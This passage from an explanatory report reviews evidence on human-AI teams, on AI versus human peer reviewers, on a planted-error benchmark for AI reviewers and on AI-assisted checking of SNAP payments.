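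The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People alone were right 55% of the time about fake hotel reviews and 81% of the time about bird species. With the AI's help, they reached 69% on the reviews, less than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, more than either alone. People who know a subject well are probably better at judging when to overrule the AI.

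Newer AI systems have not changed the average result. An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. There are exceptions, such as *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone.

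The "better of the two" is a demanding baseline because researchers identify it after seeing the results, so chance can inflate its score. An organisation also often does not know in advance whether its staff or its AI will do better. The second comparison in the update is based on only 171 of 1,955 results. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies found results in the same direction, which is direct evidence against assuming that a human who makes the final decision will improve on a strong AI.

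Dividing the work between people and AI may be more effective than having both do all of it. In the update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways. Dividing the work may also deprive people of useful help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), some people saw the AI's two most likely answers, while others answered smaller sub-questions without seeing its answers. On problems the AI had got right, the people who saw its answers scored 25 points higher. On problems it had got wrong, the two groups did not differ significantly, so hiding the AI's answers did not detectably protect people from its mistakes.

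### Do people and AI systems find different errors?

Combining AI and human reviewers is most useful if each finds errors that the other misses. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares what they find. In the study, 45 scientists assessed 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

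No human reviewer had raised about 26% of the AI criticisms, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. Between 82% and 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often important.

AI and human reviewers also had different strengths. AI reviewers were good at checking statistics and reading the submitted code, which one scientist admitted to rarely doing because it takes so long. Their most common weakness was not knowing what is normal in a field. They also claimed that papers left out things that were there. Claude, for example, criticised an air-pollution paper for failing to correct a known bias, although the paper gave an equation for doing so.

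A single AI reviewer made 27% of the points that a given human reviewer made, and another human made 26%. By this measure, an AI reviewer agrees with a human about as much as another human does. Three AI reviewers together made 46% of the human's points, but would have made about 61% if their coverage had been unrelated. The second and third added less than the first because they repeated some of the same points.

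Kim and colleagues also compared each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another. Two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of pairs, compared with about 3% for two humans. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviewers made about four criticisms each and the humans nearly nine. Two identical lists of four points would match in 25% of pairs, and two identical lists of nine in 11%. Adjusting for list length reduces the ratio of AI to human overlap from six or seven to roughly three.

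This is direct evidence that people and AI raise different criticisms. We can only infer that adding an AI reviewer to a human reduces errors more than adding a second AI to the first, because nobody had a complete list of each paper's faults. The judgements of importance are also uncertain, because two scientists assessing the same criticism agreed on its importance only 60% of the time.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

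Planting errors in a paper gives researchers a known list to check reviewers against. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors affected citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency, and ranged from subtle (a changed sign in a minor term) to blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100). They also gave the AI reviewers clean copies to measure false alarms. The table shows the share of planted errors each model found.

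| Model | Astrophysics, one-sentence request | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, one-sentence request | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

These differences are large enough to determine whether an AI check is worth having. If a human reviewer misses 30% of errors alone and catches every error the AI flags, an AI that misses 88% of errors makes review worse once its approval raises her miss rate on the errors it doesn't flag above about 34%. An AI that misses 19% can't make review worse, because she would miss at most 19% of errors overall.

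Making a check compulsory can also help. Skepthical, a system the researchers built themselves, has to retrieve and read the cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have retrieved the papers but never did. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, where the models seem to have learned the literature better.

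For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on clean copies were clearly false. But among the leading systems, 30% of flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. A reviewer should therefore verify a mathematical flag before changing anything. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones authors make, and AI models did nearly all the scoring.

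The benchmark measures AI reviewers alone, but an organisation could use the same method to measure how AI approval influences its own staff. It would plant errors in real work, show the AI's report to a random half of the reviewers, and compare how many of the AI's misses each half caught. With about 40 errors that the AI missed in each group, the organisation could probably detect a rise in the reviewers' miss rate from 30% to 60%. Detecting a rise to 40% would take about 350 such errors in each group, and more if some reviewers are much better than others.

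Planted errors could also help train reviewers, who can learn afterwards which ones they missed. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 2024 meta-analysis and found that, across studies, feedback on results, together with AI explanations, was correlated with better combined performance. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, have registered a trial with 50 students to test whether AI feedback helps people find major problems without misleading them, but have not reported results.

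### Where should reviewers spend their time?

Most organisations cannot check everything thoroughly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates ways of checking payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, before states issue them. In one method, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and staff search the riskiest ones for errors. In another, an AI system flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match a payslip. In the combined method, staff check the AI's flags first, in order of risk, and then search the cases without flags.

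Twenty-seven jurisdictions had error rates of at least 6%, the level at which states will have to pay part of the benefit costs. The combined method brought 26 of them below 6%, compared with 25 for risk ranking alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combined method and risk ranking succeeded, risk ranking typically cost about seven times as much. AI flags alone did worst because they cannot reveal income that an applicant never reported.

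This is a simulation, and no AI system read any case files. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, that 80% of its flags are correct, and that staff need five minutes per flag and fix 80% of the real errors. Staff could then check 12 flags an hour and fix about 7.7 errors (12 × 0.8 × 0.8). An ordinary search of one part of a case takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of success, so an hour of searching would succeed three times on average, even if every part contained an error. Much of the advantage follows from these assumptions, although the combined method remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when he varied them.

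Staff who work this way check only the errors the AI flagged in a case. If a case contains two detectable errors, there is a 32% chance the AI flags only one (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and the other goes unchecked. Searching flagged cases fully would catch more errors but leave less time for other cases.

The simulation also assumes that staff search unflagged cases as carefully as cases no AI has read. If the lack of a flag made them less careful, they would miss more of the errors that only they could find, as in the example of the 100 wrong outputs. An agency could mix in some cases that the AI has not read, without saying which, so that staff can't treat the lack of a flag as approval. This safeguard is an inference and would need testing.
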